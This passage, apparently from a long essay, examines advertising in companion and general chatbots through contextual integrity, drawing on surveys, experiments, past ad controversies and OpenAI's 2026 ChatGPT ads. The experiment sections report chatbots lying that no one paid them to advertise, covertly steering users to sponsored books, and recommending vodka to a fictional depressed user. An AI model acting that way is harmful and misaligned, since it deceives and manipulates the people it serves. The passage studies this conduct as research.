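Respondents may have been skimming. When Tran and colleagues made participants in a small pilot spend at least five seconds on each vignette, the survey took noticeably longer, so some people must have been spending less time than that. Participants disliked the rule, and the researchers dropped it, but they discarded responses from anyone who finished the survey in under nine minutes. Some vignettes would also have confused a careful reader. If the computer chose every option equally often, about a quarter of the vignettes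 described conversations that were anonymous but still contained identifying details.

On average, the survey's respondents did not find advertising much worse than the other purposes. Allowing for ordinary statistical error, the effect of an advertising purpose on appropriateness was somewhere between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 1.6. This makes it hard to argue that commerce is uniquely offensive in such conversations, since advertising should then have stood out more clearly from improving users' experience. But the vignettes only covered using conversations to personalize advertising. Respondents weren't told where the advertisement would appear or whether ChatGPT itself would recommend the product, so the survey tested only one of the four things the maker did to Clara.

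### Accounts of harm from targeted advertising

Ratings of imagined scenarios can't show whether anyone is worse off. Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023), in *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, asked people about their own experiences instead. They screened 1,275 American adults on Prolific, a website where people do small paid tasks, and recruited the 420 who said they had recently felt violated by behavioral advertising. Of these, 315 described an experience and 105 preferred not to. The researchers sorted the accounts into four kinds of harm:

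- psychological distress, from irritation at seeing the same advertisement again and again to the fear that a phone is listening;
- loss of autonomy, including a lack of consent, unwanted purchases, and advertisements that reveal something to other people;
- constriction of behavior, where people give up useful devices or services, or change what they say, to avoid advertisements;
- marginalization and traumatization, where advertisements single out a personal characteristic or a painful experience.

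An account could belong to more than one category. Wu and colleagues don't give the share of accounts in each category, but they report that a fifth of the accounts mentioned discomfort with how specific the advertisements were.

Many of the experiences were serious. One participant had searched for a headstone for their grandmother and then saw reminders of her death several times a day. Another, who was not out to colleagues as transgender, was looking at their phone before a meeting when a large advertisement for a trans pride flag appeared. This participant no longer opens the phone when colleagues are in the room.

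The pride flag advertisement shows that contextual integrity covers more than the face cream example suggested. A targeted advertisement can reveal something about the person it targets to a bystander. One participant was working with a colleague when lingerie advertisements filled the screen of their office computer. The five parameters can describe this case, since information about the participant's private shopping reached a colleague who had no business knowing it. The same can happen beside personal messages. A participant whose friend was getting divorced began to see advertisements for divorce lawyers, and worried about what their spouse would think if one appeared while the two were looking at something on the participant's phone.

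Several accounts also support Rachels's argument, which depends on people telling their friends less when they fear that others will find out. Some participants said they avoided discussing possible purchases or had changed how they talked to friends. One left their phone in another room when spending time with people, and another acted as if their boss might be listening. However, talking less about shopping is a much smaller loss to a friendship than no longer confiding in each other.

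Most of this caution came from a belief that phones secretly record conversations, which news organizations have repeatedly debunked. One participant closed Instagram after each use despite knowing that it supposedly didn't listen. The harm can be real even though the belief is false, because the argument depends on what people fear, not on what companies do. But the false belief makes it harder to say who is responsible. A company that never reads messages could lose its users' trust because other companies' advertisements seem to draw on private conversations.

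One credible account, such as that of a person who stopped booking therapy online, is enough to establish that a kind of harm occurs and how it comes about, but self-selected accounts like these can't show how common the harm is. Wu and colleagues recruited only people who already felt violated, asked for experiences that had affected them personally, and suggested that they mention their emotions and any changes in how they used the internet. People who had found a useful product through an advertisement had no reason to mention it. The screening does show that about a third of those asked had recently felt violated, but people who do paid tasks online may be more concerned about privacy than the general public.

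The accounts also don't clearly separate harm from justified complaint. Someone who buys clothes they can't afford, or gives up a useful device, is worse off, while someone who never agreed to a shop's tracking may have a justified complaint without having lost anything. The four categories count both as harm. Some participants' troubles, such as seeing the same clothing advertisement over and over, involve no obvious breach of an informational norm and are closer to intrusion.

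### Do people agree about the norms?

The sociologist James Rule (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* that contextual integrity relies on a consensus that doesn't exist. He says most social norms are volatile and highly contested, particularly where practices are changing quickly, as they are in privacy. Any context then allows many readings of its "correct" norms, and thinkers tend to choose the one that suits the values they already hold. Rule suspects that this flexibility explains much of the theory's appeal to policymakers, since both sides of a dispute can accept it without agreeing on what it requires.

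The 2016 study is evidence against part of Rule's argument. If norms were as contested as Rule says, the "unconcerned" should have accepted information flows that the "fundamentalists" rejected, but the two groups largely agreed. This doesn't prove a consensus, because many individuals can disagree even when the group averages are similar.

The chatbot survey suggests the opposite. The standard deviation of the appropriateness ratings, a measure of their spread, was 31 points. Picking numbers between 0 and 100 at random would have given about 29. The features of the vignettes explain only a few points of this spread, so most of it must come from differences between respondents or from careless answers. Attitudes also mattered more than they did in 2016. Respondents who trusted websites 25 points more, a typical difference, rated the sharing about 5.5 points more appropriate. Asking for consent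 instead of collecting the data secretly changed ratings by less than that.

The two studies may both be right. People have had generations to learn what a physician may do with a diagnosis, but most of the chatbot respondents had started using ChatGPT within the previous year or two. Rule's objection would then be strong for chatbots but weak for medicine. It would also support treating companion chatbots as a lacuna, as the online glossary allows, rather than claiming that advertisers break an established norm.

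Vitak and colleagues (2023) ran a vignette survey in the United States and the Netherlands, which regulate consumer privacy very differently, and found both national differences and shared concerns. Nissenbaum accepts that norms can be local, so these differences are less of a problem for her than for a company that offers one companion chatbot to the whole world.

Rule doesn't distinguish between contested norms, on which people have firm but conflicting views, and ambiguous norms, on which people aren't sure what they think. The distinction matters in practice because clearer information might settle an ambiguity but not a conflict of values. Xu and Zhang (2020) draw a similar distinction in *From Contextualizing to Context-Theorizing in Privacy Research*, arguing that a context can affect both the range of people's privacy attitudes and how uncertain those attitudes are. Researchers can't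 tell the two apart from a single rating, because a 50 may come from someone who finds the practice half acceptable or from someone with no idea. They could instead ask people to rate the same vignette twice, some weeks apart. Each person's ratings should stay stable but differ from other people's if the norm is contested, and drift if it is ambiguous.

Surveys also partly address the criticism that analysts read their own values into a context. If an analyst wrongly claims that friends expect confidentiality, a survey can reveal the mistake. But researchers still choose the recipients and the wording, and the chatbot survey shows how much the results can depend on those choices.

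### Preferences and norms

Some supporters of contextual integrity object that surveys often record people's preferences instead of norms. PrivaCI's web page *CI Washing Bingo* lists "Preferences not norms" among common misuses of the theory. It criticizes researchers for substituting individual settings, consent clicks or privacy preferences for norms, which are collective and don't reduce to personal choice.

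A preference is what someone wants for themselves, while a norm is what people in a context expect of each other and would criticize each other for ignoring. Ben might prefer that his friends never mention his age, without thinking it wrong if they did. Clara might not mind if a marketer read her messages, and still think that a friend shouldn't pass messages to marketers. Only a norm can support the claim that a flow is a prima facie violation. A survey that averaged preferences could miss a norm that most people respect but few personally need, such as the confidentiality of treatment for a rare disease.

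How far this objection applies depends on how the questions were worded. In the chatbot survey, respondents who said that a use of their data would concern them were reporting a feeling. Asking whether a use is "appropriate" comes closer to measuring a norm, but respondents were judging the use of their own data and may have reported their preferences.

The "privacy expectations" of the 2016 study are ambiguous in another way. People may expect something because they predict it or because they feel entitled to it, and they can do one without the other. Tran and colleagues' respondents mostly doubted that their chats would stay private, but disapproved of sharing them. A researcher who asked only for predictions would mistake this resignation for acceptance.

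PrivaCI also denies that anonymity is a transmission principle, because it describes what the information contains, not the condition under which it is shared. This undermines the main conclusion of the chatbot survey. Tran and colleagues count consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details as transmission principles, and conclude that only the transmission principle affected people's judgments. If anonymity and the removal of identifying details belong to the type of information instead, then two parameters affected those judgments.

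Surveys are still useful despite this objection, because when people of very different temperaments call the same practice inappropriate, a shared norm is a more likely explanation than a coincidence of tastes. But a survey can show only that people hold a norm. An analyst still has to ask whether the norm deserves respect, as critics of the theory's conservatism insist. For companion chatbots, researchers could get closer to a norm by asking people about someone else's conversation, such as Clara's. They could ask whether the maker did wrong to take money for the recommendation, whether most people would think so, and whether it would still be wrong if Clara didn't mind.

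## What experiments show about advertisements in conversation

In a survey, researchers describe a practice and ask people what they think of it. Someone whose friend or chatbot secretly works for a sponsor isn't given that description and may react differently. Experimenters put people in that position, or ask them to imagine it, and vary the details. The results help show which of the maker's four acts toward Clara (reading what she confided, inserting the message, hiding the payment and using the companion's voice) affect what people think and do.

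### Paying a friend to recommend something

Marketing researchers have long studied cases like Ana's, because many companies reward customers who bring in people they know. In *Sales and Sincerity*, Tuk, Verlegh and colleagues (2008) asked 103 students to imagine doing an assignment with Paul, a fellow student they didn't know. Paul praises a magazine and gives them his copy. At home they find a subscription coupon with his name already filled in, so that he will get €10 in gift vouchers if they subscribe.

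Before reading about Paul, the students searched a grid of letters for hidden words. Some looked for words from the marketplace, such as "price" and "store," and others for words from student life, such as "lecturer" and "pencil." The words were meant to make them think, without realizing it, of either sales or their relations with other students. Some students also had to remember eight digits while they read, which left them less attention for Paul.

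Among the distracted students, those who had searched for student words found Paul less sincere (4.03 compared with 4.67 on a seven-point scale) but were more inclined to take up his offer (4.65 compared with 3.61). Tuk and colleagues had predicted this, because people are used to turning down salespeople but not their peers. Students who could give Paul their full attention showed no significant difference. The result supports the idea that an advertiser gains by taking on a friend's role, and suggests that this can work even when people disapprove somewhat.

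In a second experiment, all the students searched for student words, and half of them read that Paul had mentioned the €10 himself. They judged him more sincere if he had (4.72 against 3.95), but only when they weren't distracted. His openness had no significant effect on their interest in subscribing. However, the coupon revealed the payment to everyone, and the researchers excluded 28 students who overlooked the payment or misremembered whether Paul had mentioned it. The experiment compared hearing about the money from Paul with learning of it only from the coupon, so it doesn't cover Ben, who never finds out that the mattress company paid Ana.

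Verlegh, Ryu and colleagues (2013), in *Receiver responses to rewarded referrals*, asked 151 South Korean students to name either one of their closest friends or a casual acquaintance, and to imagine that person recommending an English-language school. In some versions the person received a shopping voucher worth about $30 as a reward, and in some of these the person also mentioned being happy about it. The students then rated the school from −5 to +5.

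| Who recommended the school | No reward | Reward, not mentioned | Reward, mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A close friend | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.39 |
| An acquaintance | 2.81 | 0.40 | 1.15 |

An acquaintance's recommendation lost most of its value once there was a voucher, whether or not the acquaintance mentioned it. A close friend's recommendation lost almost nothing if the friend didn't mention the voucher, but about a point if the friend did. The students knew about the voucher in every rewarded version, but they gave a silent friend the benefit of the doubt. This gives someone like Ana a reason not to mention the voucher. However, the students rated only the school, so their answers don't show how the voucher would affect the friendship.

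The two studies measured different effects of disclosure. Tuk and colleagues found that it improved judgments of Paul's sincerity, while Verlegh and colleagues found that it worsened judgments of what the close friend recommended. These findings are compatible because a person can respect a friend's honesty and still discount the advice.

Two more experiments by Verlegh and colleagues help show whether people object to commerce itself. In one, a new acquaintance called Kim recommends a phone company at a party. When Kim raised the subject, a $20 reward for her cut people's willingness to give her their email address from 4.40 to 2.00 on a seven-point scale. When they had asked her for advice, it fell only from 5.03 to 4.16. This fits the suggestion that people object less to a paid recommendation when it answers a direct question. In the other experiment, a cash-like reward lowered ratings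 of an acquaintance's recommendation from 3.25 to 1.69. With a symbolic reward, of which a gift to charity is the usual example, they were 2.98. People seem to mind the recommender's private gain more than the incentive itself.

Payment may also affect the person who makes the recommendation. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Rewarding Recipients on Online Referral Behavior* (Dimoka, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in which people were more willing to refer others when the other person would get a reward. That reward had less effect when the referrer would get one too. This is only a hint that a commission could weaken Ana's concern for Clara.

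These studies of paid recommendations all test what happens when the payment is hidden, when the listener trusts the speaker, or both. Nobody in them reveals anything told in confidence, so a breach of privacy can't explain the listener's reaction.

### Advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment on advertisements embedded in chatbots, which they described in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) and published the following year as *Ads that Talk Back*. They recruited 179 Americans on the pretext of assessing a chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for about half an hour, first for tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, and then for whatever they liked.

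About a third of the participants got ordinary answers. For another third, the software inferred their interests, demographics and personality from what they typed, and mentioned a relevant product in its replies without labeling it as an advertisement. The rest got the same kind of advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Within each group, some people used OpenAI's GPT-4o and others used the weaker GPT-3.5.

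Depending on the advertising group, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertisements. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned two learning websites just because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link missed it, and at most four clicked on it.

Participants rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabeled advertisements than with none. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. With labeled advertisements, the chatbot scored lower on every measure than with unlabeled ones, but still higher on credibility and helpfulness than with none. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and one participant described it as more of a salesperson. Each combination of model and condition had only about 30 participants, so these comparisons are rough.

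Most of the complaints came later, in the questions about advertising. Twenty-six people named manipulation as a drawback, and others called the advertisements intrusive or biased. One participant found a plug for the design website Canva in their cover letter. Another had asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. "It LIED to me," this person wrote. But people who had seen no advertisements also disliked the idea, so some of the complaints reflect a general opinion rather than a bad experience.

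Adding advertisements changed three things at once, because the software read what people typed, inserted a product and presented it in the chatbot's voice. Only the comparison between labeled and unlabeled advertisements isolates the effect of concealment. No participants saw the same products in a separate box, so the experiment can't show whether embedding the products in the chatbot's replies made people trust them more.

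The Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, where Tang works, announced "new research" on the subject in April 2026 in *You Probably Wouldn’t Notice If an AI Chatbot Slipped Ads* (2026). Tang and Shin (2026) describe that research in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, and it is the same experiment with the same 179 people. They write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. The evidence is mainly what participants said about themselves. For instance, some said they planned to follow the chatbot's meal plan, but only seven people clicked on any link in its replies.

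### Steering an actual choice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recorded people's choices directly. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

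| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near the top of search results, unlabeled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot argued for them, unlabeled | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The chatbot argued for them, with labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

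Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

Putting sponsored books first in a conversation had little effect, but having chatbots argue for them had a much larger effect. Chatbots that hid their intent were less persuasive because they toned down their sales talk, but they were still more effective than placement alone, and few people noticed the intent.

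The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. More than half of the people who knew that the chatbot would promote certain books chose one of them.

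The models' tactics may explain why. They praised the sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the others or described them flatly, and these two tactics were better predictors of a sponsored choice than any form of praise. A label on one book doesn't show readers that the lukewarm description of the next is part of the same pitch. The researchers observed these tactics without controlling them, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

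The experiment tests the effects of inserting ads, concealing them and delivering them in the chatbot's voice, but not of targeting them, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. The chatbot adapted its pitch to the tastes people mentioned while shopping, but it passed no personal information to an advertiser. An analyst using the five parameters would therefore find little to object to in this experiment, although it showed the clearest effect on choice of any of these studies.

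It is less clear whether people chose these books because they trusted the chatbot, since no group read the same one-sided descriptions on a shop's website or heard them from a salesperson. Persistent sales talk from any source may have produced some of the increase.

### Inside the answer or after it

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing embedded with adjacent advertisements. It placed the same short advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it in 258 chatbot conversations. Readers compared these versions in pairs, once with a "Sponsored" marker and once without, and answered six questions about each pair, for 18,576 judgments in all.

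From the answers, Ai and colleagues calculated a score *v* for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 for each would mean that readers had no favorite. Leaving aside ties and the order in which readers saw the versions, the chance that a reader prefers position A to position B is:

v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

When advertisements had no label, readers most preferred them late in the answer (0.352), followed by after the answer (0.281). When advertisements were labeled, readers preferred them after the answer (0.364) over late in the answer (0.252). By the formula, about 44% of readers with a preference between these two positions would put an unlabeled advertisement after the answer, compared with 59% for a labeled one. Few readers wanted the advertisement before the answer in either case.

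Readers liked unlabeled advertisements best where they blended in, but they wanted labeled ones out of the way. A company that tested only unlabeled advertisements and relied on users' ratings would learn to make advertisements harder to notice.

This study examines how concealment changes people's view of advertisements inserted into replies. It did not test whether people notice the advertisements, because the readers knew that every version contained one. They were also judging other people's conversations and never had the option of an answer without an advertisement. Even the advertisement placed after the answer was text attached to the reply, so the study did not test a truly adjacent advertisement in its own box.

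### A demonstration with no participants

People choosing a novel or planning meals have little in common with someone who turns to a chatbot in distress. Erickson's fictional user with symptoms of depression comes closest to such a person. The replies Erickson prompted, including a recommendation of vodka, show that a widely used system could, when instructed, embed undisclosed advertisements in replies written in a trusted voice.

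Those replies can't show whether a depressed person would notice the advertisement, believe it, buy the product or get worse. Erickson cites early evidence that people may trust health information from a conversational system more than from a search engine, which makes the worry reasonable. But a direct test would mean showing vodka advertisements to depressed people who don't know they are seeing advertisements, which no ethics committee should allow.

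### When nobody notices

These findings show a problem with measuring harm by how people feel. People who don't notice an advertisement can't resent it, and with GPT-4o they even rated the answers as more credible. Labeling the advertisement made participants warier of the chatbot, and disclosing the voucher made a close friend's advice less welcome. If we judged harm by complaints alone, we would conclude that the best-disguised advertisements are the least harmful and that disclosure is what does harm.

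Under contextual integrity, a flow of information can breach a norm even if nobody notices. Tang and colleagues' software profiled the people in both advertising groups to choose products for them, whether or not they saw the label. If that profiling broke a norm, it did so for the contented users too. One participant who clicked on the label found the profile behind it "creepy."

It is harder to show that the breach causes harm. The argument adapted from Rachels depends on people's fear of leaks, so if most users don't notice most embedded advertisements, the predicted damage may not begin until there is a scandal.

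Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation fits the evidence better because it locates the harm in how people decide, so hidden influence counts whether or not they ever feel it. Whether people also end up with something worse is a separate question, and Salvi and colleagues' experiment provides much better evidence that participants were steered than that they lost out. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, but it may equally show that people didn't care much, since most gave up a book worth about $7 for one dollar.

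People's reactions after they learn the truth are a better guide to whether they have a complaint. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books had sponsors and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants also felt angry and tricked after they noticed the disclosure. However, learning that you were in an experiment on manipulation may itself cause some resentment, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

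Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 48 people in April 2025 about advertisements in chatbot answers. Some 65% called them unacceptable and 4% acceptable. One respondent feared hidden advertisements because people who trust AI often fail to notice them. The survey is very small, but it shows why silence about an advertisement isn't consent, since someone can object to the practice in general and still miss it when it happens to them.

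### Short sessions and long relationships

Salvi and colleagues' participants typically spent 11 minutes on the whole study, and Tang and colleagues' about half an hour. They had no history with the chatbot, took part for a small payment, and did mostly practical tasks. Clara has told her companion things that she tells nobody else. She might trust its recommendations far more than these participants did, or she might know its habits so well that she would notice at once if it suddenly began praising a face cream. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated conversations could either strengthen persuasion or make people more skeptical.

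The students who thought of a close friend had a real relationship in mind, but they only imagined the voucher. Nobody checked whether they would have confided less in that friend a month later. The harms that Rachels's and Figueroa's arguments predict, such as holding back or doubting a kind word, would take time to appear, and none of these researchers followed anyone long enough to see them.

A longer study seems feasible. Researchers could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot, show a random half of them labeled advertisements for several months, and compare how much the two groups confide. Testing hidden advertisements would be harder to justify, because users couldn't agree to them in advance without spoiling the test. Researchers would have to reveal the advertisements at the end, and the most useful measurement would be how much people told their companions after learning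 about them.

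## What happened when services put advertising into personal communication

Companies have placed advertising in personal communication since the 1990s, reaching far more people over a far longer period than any experiment has. Users were not randomly assigned to these services, and the services differed in many ways, so people may have protested against one and not another for several reasons. The cases still allow a rough test of contextual integrity. If the theory explains what people object to, the strongest protests should have been against services that sent personal information where it didn't belong, rather than services that only added a sales message.

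### Advertisements chosen by reading the mail

Google launched Gmail in April 2004 with far more free storage than its rivals. To pay for it, Google used software to scan each message and show related advertisements beside it. Within days, 31 privacy and civil liberties groups asked Google in an open letter to suspend the service, and a California state senator introduced a bill to restrict the scanning. Google replied that no person read the mail and that every provider already scanned messages for spam.

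Spam filters are a good comparison because they read the same words and pass them to nobody new, yet few people mind them. The software differs in use, since a filter serves the people writing to each other and the advertising software served Google's customers. The five parameters capture this difference only if the analyst counts the advertising business as a separate recipient or adds a parameter for use, as Anupam Datta proposed.

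Consent was also a problem. Gmail's users had accepted its terms, but Google's software scanned emails they received from people on other services, who had not.

The protest faded, and Gmail grew to more than a billion users. In June 2017, thirteen years after the protest, Google announced that it would stop using the contents of consumer mail to personalize advertisements. This ended a practice that violated contextual integrity, but Google apparently made the change for business reasons. It already didn't scan mail in the paid business version for advertising, but some companies had wrongly believed that it did. Google continued to show advertisements in consumer Gmail, choosing them using other data about the user.

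### Purchases and jokes that became promotions

Facebook launched Beacon in November 2007. When a user bought something from a partner website, the website reported the purchase to Facebook, which announced it to the user's friends unless the user noticed a small alert and declined. In the best-known case, a man bought a diamond ring as a surprise for his wife, and she learned of it from Facebook.

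The activist group MoveOn collected more than 50,000 signatures against Beacon. Within a month, Facebook required users' approval for each announcement, and Mark Zuckerberg apologized and let people turn Beacon off altogether. Facebook closed it in 2009 while settling a lawsuit. An analyst using the five parameters could have predicted trouble, because a shop was telling a customer's friends what the customer had bought.

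The theory is harder to apply to Sponsored Stories, which Facebook introduced in 2011. If someone "liked" a company's page or posted about its product, the company could pay to show the like or post to the person's friends, with the person's name and picture. Nick Bergus posted a joke about a 55-gallon drum of personal lubricant for sale on Amazon, and Facebook then showed the joke to his friends as an advertisement.

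Bergus's friends could already see the post, so the information reached nobody new. His complaint was that Facebook had made him a salesman. An analyst can say that the transmission principle changed, because Facebook was now showing the post for money, but that hardly captures the complaint. In Ana's case, a friend secretly sells her own influence, whereas Facebook sold Bergus's influence without asking him. In Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy problems, this is appropriation, the use of someone's identity for another party's purposes.

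Facebook labeled these advertisements as sponsored, but users still objected to the commercial use of their names and pictures, and sued. Facebook retired the format in 2014, after a settlement, though it continued to show friends' likes alongside some advertisements.

### The gaps between contexts

The philosopher Gordon Hull and the computer scientists Heather Lipford and Celine Latulipe applied contextual integrity to Facebook in 2011. They argued that people keep their privacy offline by moving between many separate social settings, and that Facebook lacked many of those divisions. They called the missing divisions contextual gaps and examined two features that exposed them.

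Facebook's Applications feature let outside developers offer games and quizzes on the site. Someone who installed a quiz gave its developer information about their friends as well as themselves, and the friends had little way of knowing. Hull and his co-authors considered this a clear violation of the norms of information flow. It also undermined individual choice, since a friend's installation might have given the developer some of a person's data before that person decided whether to install the quiz.

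They found the other feature, the News Feed, harder to judge. It gathered friends' updates into one stream, and hundreds of thousands of users protested when it appeared in 2006. But friends could already look up each update, and users could stop the flow of updates by removing a friend. Whether the feed broke a norm depended partly on what "friend" meant on Facebook, which the site's design helped determine. By 2011 there was evidence that users had come to accept the feed.

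Hull and his co-authors concluded that many of these problems were design failures, and that an interface that made the information flows visible would reduce them. Such an interface would have helped with Applications and perhaps with Beacon, where many people missed the alert, but it wouldn't have helped Bergus, who could see what Facebook was doing with his joke.

### A slogan under everyone's letters

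Hotmail, one of the first free web-based email services, opened in 1996 and added a line to the bottom of its users' outgoing messages inviting the recipient to get a free account. The investor Tim Draper suggested the line and wanted it to begin "P.S. I love you." Hotmail signed up about 12 million people in a year and a half, and the line drew little lasting protest.

| Service | What information moved | What appeared, and in whose voice | Who objected | What changed |
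| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotmail's line, from 1996 | Almost none, since the sender's address already named Hotmail | A slogan at the foot of the sender's own letter | Few people | Very little |
| Gmail scanning, 2004–2017 | The contents of mail, to Google's advertising software | Advertisements beside the letter, in the advertiser's voice | Privacy groups and some lawmakers | Google ended the scanning for advertisements but kept the advertisements |
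| Beacon, 2007–2009 | Purchases, from shops to Facebook and friends | An announcement about the user | Users and campaigners | Facebook required approval within a month, then closed it |
| Sponsored Stories, 2011–2014 | Likes and posts, mostly to friends who could already see them | A labeled advertisement with the user's name and picture | Users whose names appeared | Facebook retired the format |

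The theory predicts the Hotmail case correctly. The line put commerce in the middle of personal letters, but it revealed nothing new about the sender. Anyone who thinks commerce has no place in communication between friends should have expected an outcry. Perhaps people saw the line as separate from the letter, like the printer's name on the back of a birthday card.

Other explanations are just as plausible. The line was short, it paid for something useful, and few organizations were watching free email in 1996. The wording could also have mattered. Draper's version would have made the sender appear to declare love in order to sell an email account, which might have annoyed people even though it passed on no more information.

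Beacon was the clearest breach of the four and the quickest to fail. It was also the most visible, because the wrong people saw the information and the user soon found out, whereas Gmail's software worked out of sight. To separate the effect of the breach from that of its visibility, we would need a service that collects data from shops about people's purchases without announcing them to anyone, as advertising in ChatGPT now does.

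### How an advertisement gets into ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. The month before, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had set out five principles: advertising should support wider access to AI; it should never influence answers; conversations should stay private from advertisers; users should control how the company uses their data and always have a way to avoid advertisements; and the company should put trust before revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year and had reached more than 40 countries.

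The advertisement normally appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a label. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, explains how the system picks it. An advertiser writes "context hints" describing the conversations or topics where its product may be relevant. The system compares these hints and the advertisement itself with the subject and intent of the current conversation. Eligible advertisements then compete in a relevance-weighted, second-price auction.

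OpenAI doesn't give the formula in the guide, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. A mattress company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.6, and a tea company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.9. The mattress company scores 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 and the tea company scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the tea company wins. It pays only enough to match its rival's score, which is 3.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $3.33. A bidder can therefore win with a lower bid if its product suits the conversation better, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to understand conversations well.

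OpenAI does two of the four things the maker did to Clara. It reads the conversation to choose the product and inserts a commercial message, but it labels the message and does not write it in ChatGPT's voice. Its policy lets it remove advertisements that imitate that voice. The arrangement closely resembles Gmail's in 2004, except that OpenAI also answers the user's messages.

OpenAI promises that advertisers never see chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. But advertisers may add tracking codes to their links, so a company that wrote hints about insomnia for matching its ads can guess why a visitor came. The guess may be wrong, because hints only guide the matching, but the visitor probably doesn't know that the click lets the company guess at all.

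### Does ChatGPT use past chats?

Press accounts differ on whether earlier conversations affect which ads ChatGPT shows. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that they did not, "at least not yet," and would only if a user opted in. But OpenAI listed past chats as one of the inputs in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the post that launched the American test. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, pointed out that the denials hold for only one of the two modes of advertising.

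The company's own documents confirm this. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated August 24, describes three options for people who don't pay for an advertisement-free plan:

| Option | What OpenAI uses to choose advertisements | Legal basis it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized advertisements | Past chats, the current chat, reactions to earlier advertisements, information from advertisers | The user's consent |
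| Generic advertisements | The current chat, location, time of day, type of device | The legitimate interests of OpenAI and others |
| Free, without advertisements | Nothing, but the user gets a more limited service | None needed for showing advertisements |

ChatGPT uses past chats to choose advertisements only when personalization is available and switched on. According to OpenAI's FAQ *Ads in ChatGPT*, personalized advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. A free user in Paris therefore sees advertisements based on the current conversation, while one in Chicago may also see advertisements based on last week's conversations.

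Calling these advertisements "generic" is slightly misleading. When a user refuses personalization, the service still uses the current conversation to choose advertisements, and that conversation may contain the most personal thing the user has ever typed. Users can avoid this only by choosing the option without advertisements or a more expensive plan.

Under the European policy, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what people buy. With Beacon, shops likewise told Facebook about purchases, but Facebook then told the customers' friends. OpenAI uses the information to measure and select advertisements and does not announce the purchases. Advertising companies have collected purchase information in this way for years without anything like the anger over Beacon. This suggests that much of the anger came from seeing the consequences, although a shop's customers might object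 just as strongly if they knew about the collection.

### Rules that move in small steps

In January, OpenAI said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April the company stopped blocking advertisements by default around medical, legal and financial advice, but still excluded them from sensitive conversations. The article also cites a test by the marketing firm SE Ranking, in which ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of commercial prompts about health care. These prompts were shopping questions, so the result is not evidence that advertisements appeared when people disclosed illness or distress.

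OpenAI also changed its privacy policies. In June 2026 its European policy listed seven purposes for using personal data, and advertising was not one of them, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The list included advertising by late August. The Keyword reported that in the United States, a policy revised in April disclosed that OpenAI shared cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, and that marketing cookies were on by default for free users.

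This is roughly the gradual shift in norms that Diamantis warned about. But the rules have become more specific about vulnerable people. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, excludes ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or a real person's grief, loneliness or relationship distress. It also bans ads for health-related products that "prey on body image."

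As written, these rules would keep advertisements out of Clara's conversation about her face. But they depend on software recognizing her distress, and a passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily keep advertisements out of a conversation. A rule about where advertisements appear also doesn't by itself determine whether what she confided on Monday can influence the advertisement she sees on Tuesday, when she asks for gift ideas.

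### Who sees the advertisements

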